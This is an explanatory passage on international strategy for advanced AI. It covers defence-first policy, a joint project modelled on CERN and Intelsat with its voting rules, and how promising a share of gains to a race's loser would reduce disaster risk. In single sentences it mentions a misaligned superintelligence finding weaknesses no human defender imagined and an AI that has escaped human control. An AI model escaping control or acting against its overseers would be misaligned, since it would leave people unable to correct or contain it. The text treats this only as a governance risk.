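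If a dangerous technology will arrive sooner or later, it still matters what arrives before it. European sailors might not have caused such terrible epidemics in the Americas if somebody had invented vaccines before the age of long sea voyages. *Differential technology development* applies this idea by speeding up technologies that reduce risk and, where possible, delaying those that increase it. Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology:

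- *Safety technologies* change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. For AI, the main example is alignment research.
- *Defensive technologies* protect people from the danger, as a vaccine does.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk. Chemists who can make mirror molecules for medicines do not need mirror bacteria.

Anthropic tried a version of this in cybersecurity. In March 2026 it found that its model Mythos could hack as well as a national government. The next month it announced Project Glasswing, to help defenders find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had tools as good. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis.

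Safety methods are also worth giving to a rival. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that solved alignment would have good reason to publish the solution. Publishing it may be difficult, however, since a method that makes an AI more obedient could also make it more useful as a weapon.

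Researchers at RAND want national strategy to put defence first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would also protect power grids, prepare for disasters, and hide and disperse data centres so that no single attack could destroy American AI. Another RAND analysis suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI might later overtake the winner if it coped better with the damage.

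All this depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI reaching superhuman ability in some fields years before others, so there would be time to respond to each new danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could let one country leap ahead. In that case, defences designed for the previous year's AI might be useless.

Defence is most promising against criminals and terrorists, because cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and more secure software protect people whoever is attacking them. It would help much less against a misaligned superintelligence, which might find weaknesses that no human defender had imagined. It also could not protect wild plants and animals from mirror bacteria.

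Some defences can make a rival feel less safe. A perfect missile shield would let a country launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly for that reason. Work on defences against germs can also look like preparation for using them. Rendall and colleagues note that researchers still do not know whether or how they could tilt superintelligence towards defence.

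### A joint project on the model of CERN or Intelsat

Governments could also end the race to build advanced AI by building it together. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve countries founded in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Publishing suits particle physics, which has little immediate commercial or military value, but it would be dangerous for an AI that anyone could copy and misuse.

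Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a more commercial model. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States had the technology and money to build such a system alone, but it chose to share ownership with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and gain influence in poorer countries. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

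| | How Intelsat divided it |
|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Members invested capital and received a return on it. They could also own the ground stations in their countries |
| **Votes, 1964** | In proportion to expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and at least 50.5 per cent later |
| **Important decisions** | The United States needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. For budgets, contracts and some other matters, this fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement |
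| **Votes from 1973** | No more than 40 per cent for the United States, however much it used the system |
| **Technology** | Members had free access to inventions and technical information |
| **Contracts** | Companies received work in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive |

Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent of the votes. The United States therefore needed some European support for important decisions, but the Europeans could not block decisions covered by the 60-day rule forever. The founders reached their first agreement just two years after Congress authorised the system, partly because they postponed the hardest questions. The United States got control while the main technical choices were still open, and in return accepted less power later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited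 continent by 1969.

Forethought acknowledges that advanced AI would matter far more to armies than communications satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it. But the United States now depends more on its partners. It needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands, whereas in 1964 its partners had no comparable technology to withhold.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives a tentative design based on Intelsat. A few democracies would found the project and divide control of its computers and trained models, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. According to the paper, most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

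The main difficulty with the Intelsat model is that it left out the Soviet Union, which later set up its own smaller system. Two blocs racing to superintelligence might not coexist as safely as two satellite networks can. Forethought recognises that including China could reduce the danger of a race or a war, although it would make negotiations slower and technical secrets harder to share. It also suggests offering outsiders some access and benefits. If the project kept its monopoly by banning frontier training elsewhere, it would need the same inspections as a treaty limit.

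### How sharing the gains would affect a race

Cankaya and Krys (2024), in *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, reply to Aschenbrenner that countries could share the benefits of advanced AI, and even some of the power over it. A promise to share would give the loser of a race something to look forward to, which should make both sides more careful.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how much difference this might make. Suppose the winner promises the loser a share *q* of the gains. The loser then receives *q*/(1 − *q*) as much as the winner, which reduces the enmity between them from 1 to (1 − 2*q*)/(1 − *q*). For two teams with µ = 1, the chance of disaster becomes:

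| Share promised to the loser | Enmity | If nobody knows who is ahead | If both know the leader is 0.1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| A quarter | 0.67 | 25% | 85% |
| A third | 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| 45 per cent | 0.18 | 0% | 45% |
| Half | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, promising a third of the gains removes the danger when both teams are uncertain, but barely helps in a close race where each knows the other's position. Sharing would therefore work best if governments agreed on it early.

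The calculation also assumes that each side believes the promise and cares only about its share. A country that had gained overwhelming power could stop paying, and Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the bargain. Giving partners part of the ownership and control from the start would be more convincing. Sharing medicines and income would be safer than sharing the technology itself, which can create new dangers. Atoms for Peace, for example, helped spread the skills for making bombs.

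### Rules on conduct

Governments can restrict how states use a technology without restricting the technology itself. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them in battle. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Sandberg notes that interest in blinding weapons now seems low, though some countries have developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get around the ban.

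Similar rules for AI could forbid attacks on hospitals, power grids or the systems that control nuclear weapons. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* favours such norms and continuous communication between countries over a global regulator or a pause. It argues that no major power will give up capabilities its adversaries are developing. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China also promise not to attack each other's AI projects or use new capabilities to dominate others. The first promise would contradict a policy of deterrence by sabotage.

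Rules on conduct need little inspection because other countries can often see when one is broken, although it may be hard to prove who ordered a cyberattack. These rules can keep a crisis from getting worse, but they do not slow a race, and a government's promise does not constrain an AI that has escaped human control.

### The cooperation each course still needs

| Course | What rivals would still have to do | Likely danger if they refuse |
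|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence by sabotage** | Discuss red lines and let each other observe AI projects | Attacks based on guesses |
| **A decisive lead** | Accept the winner's rules without going to war | Preventive attack or a reckless final sprint |
| **Defence first** | Share safety methods and warnings of common dangers | Accidents and attacks spread from less protected countries |
| **A joint project** | Join it, or stop training rival frontier models | A race between blocs |
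| **Rules on conduct** | Agree which acts to forbid and help identify violators | Retaliation against the wrong country |

A defence-first strategy needs the least agreement, because a country can repair its software and stock vaccines whatever its rivals do. A joint project probably needs the most, since members have to share money, secrets and control. A decisive lead needs more cooperation than it first appears to, because the leader's allies have to enforce the same chip controls and its rival has to accept defeat peacefully.

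Governments cannot freely combine these courses. Hiding and scattering data centres would protect them from attack, but it would also make a rival's progress harder to judge and a later limit on computing harder to verify. Governments could prepare for pandemics, repair software and protect trained models from theft now without making a later treaty more difficult, because none of these measures would make chips harder to count.
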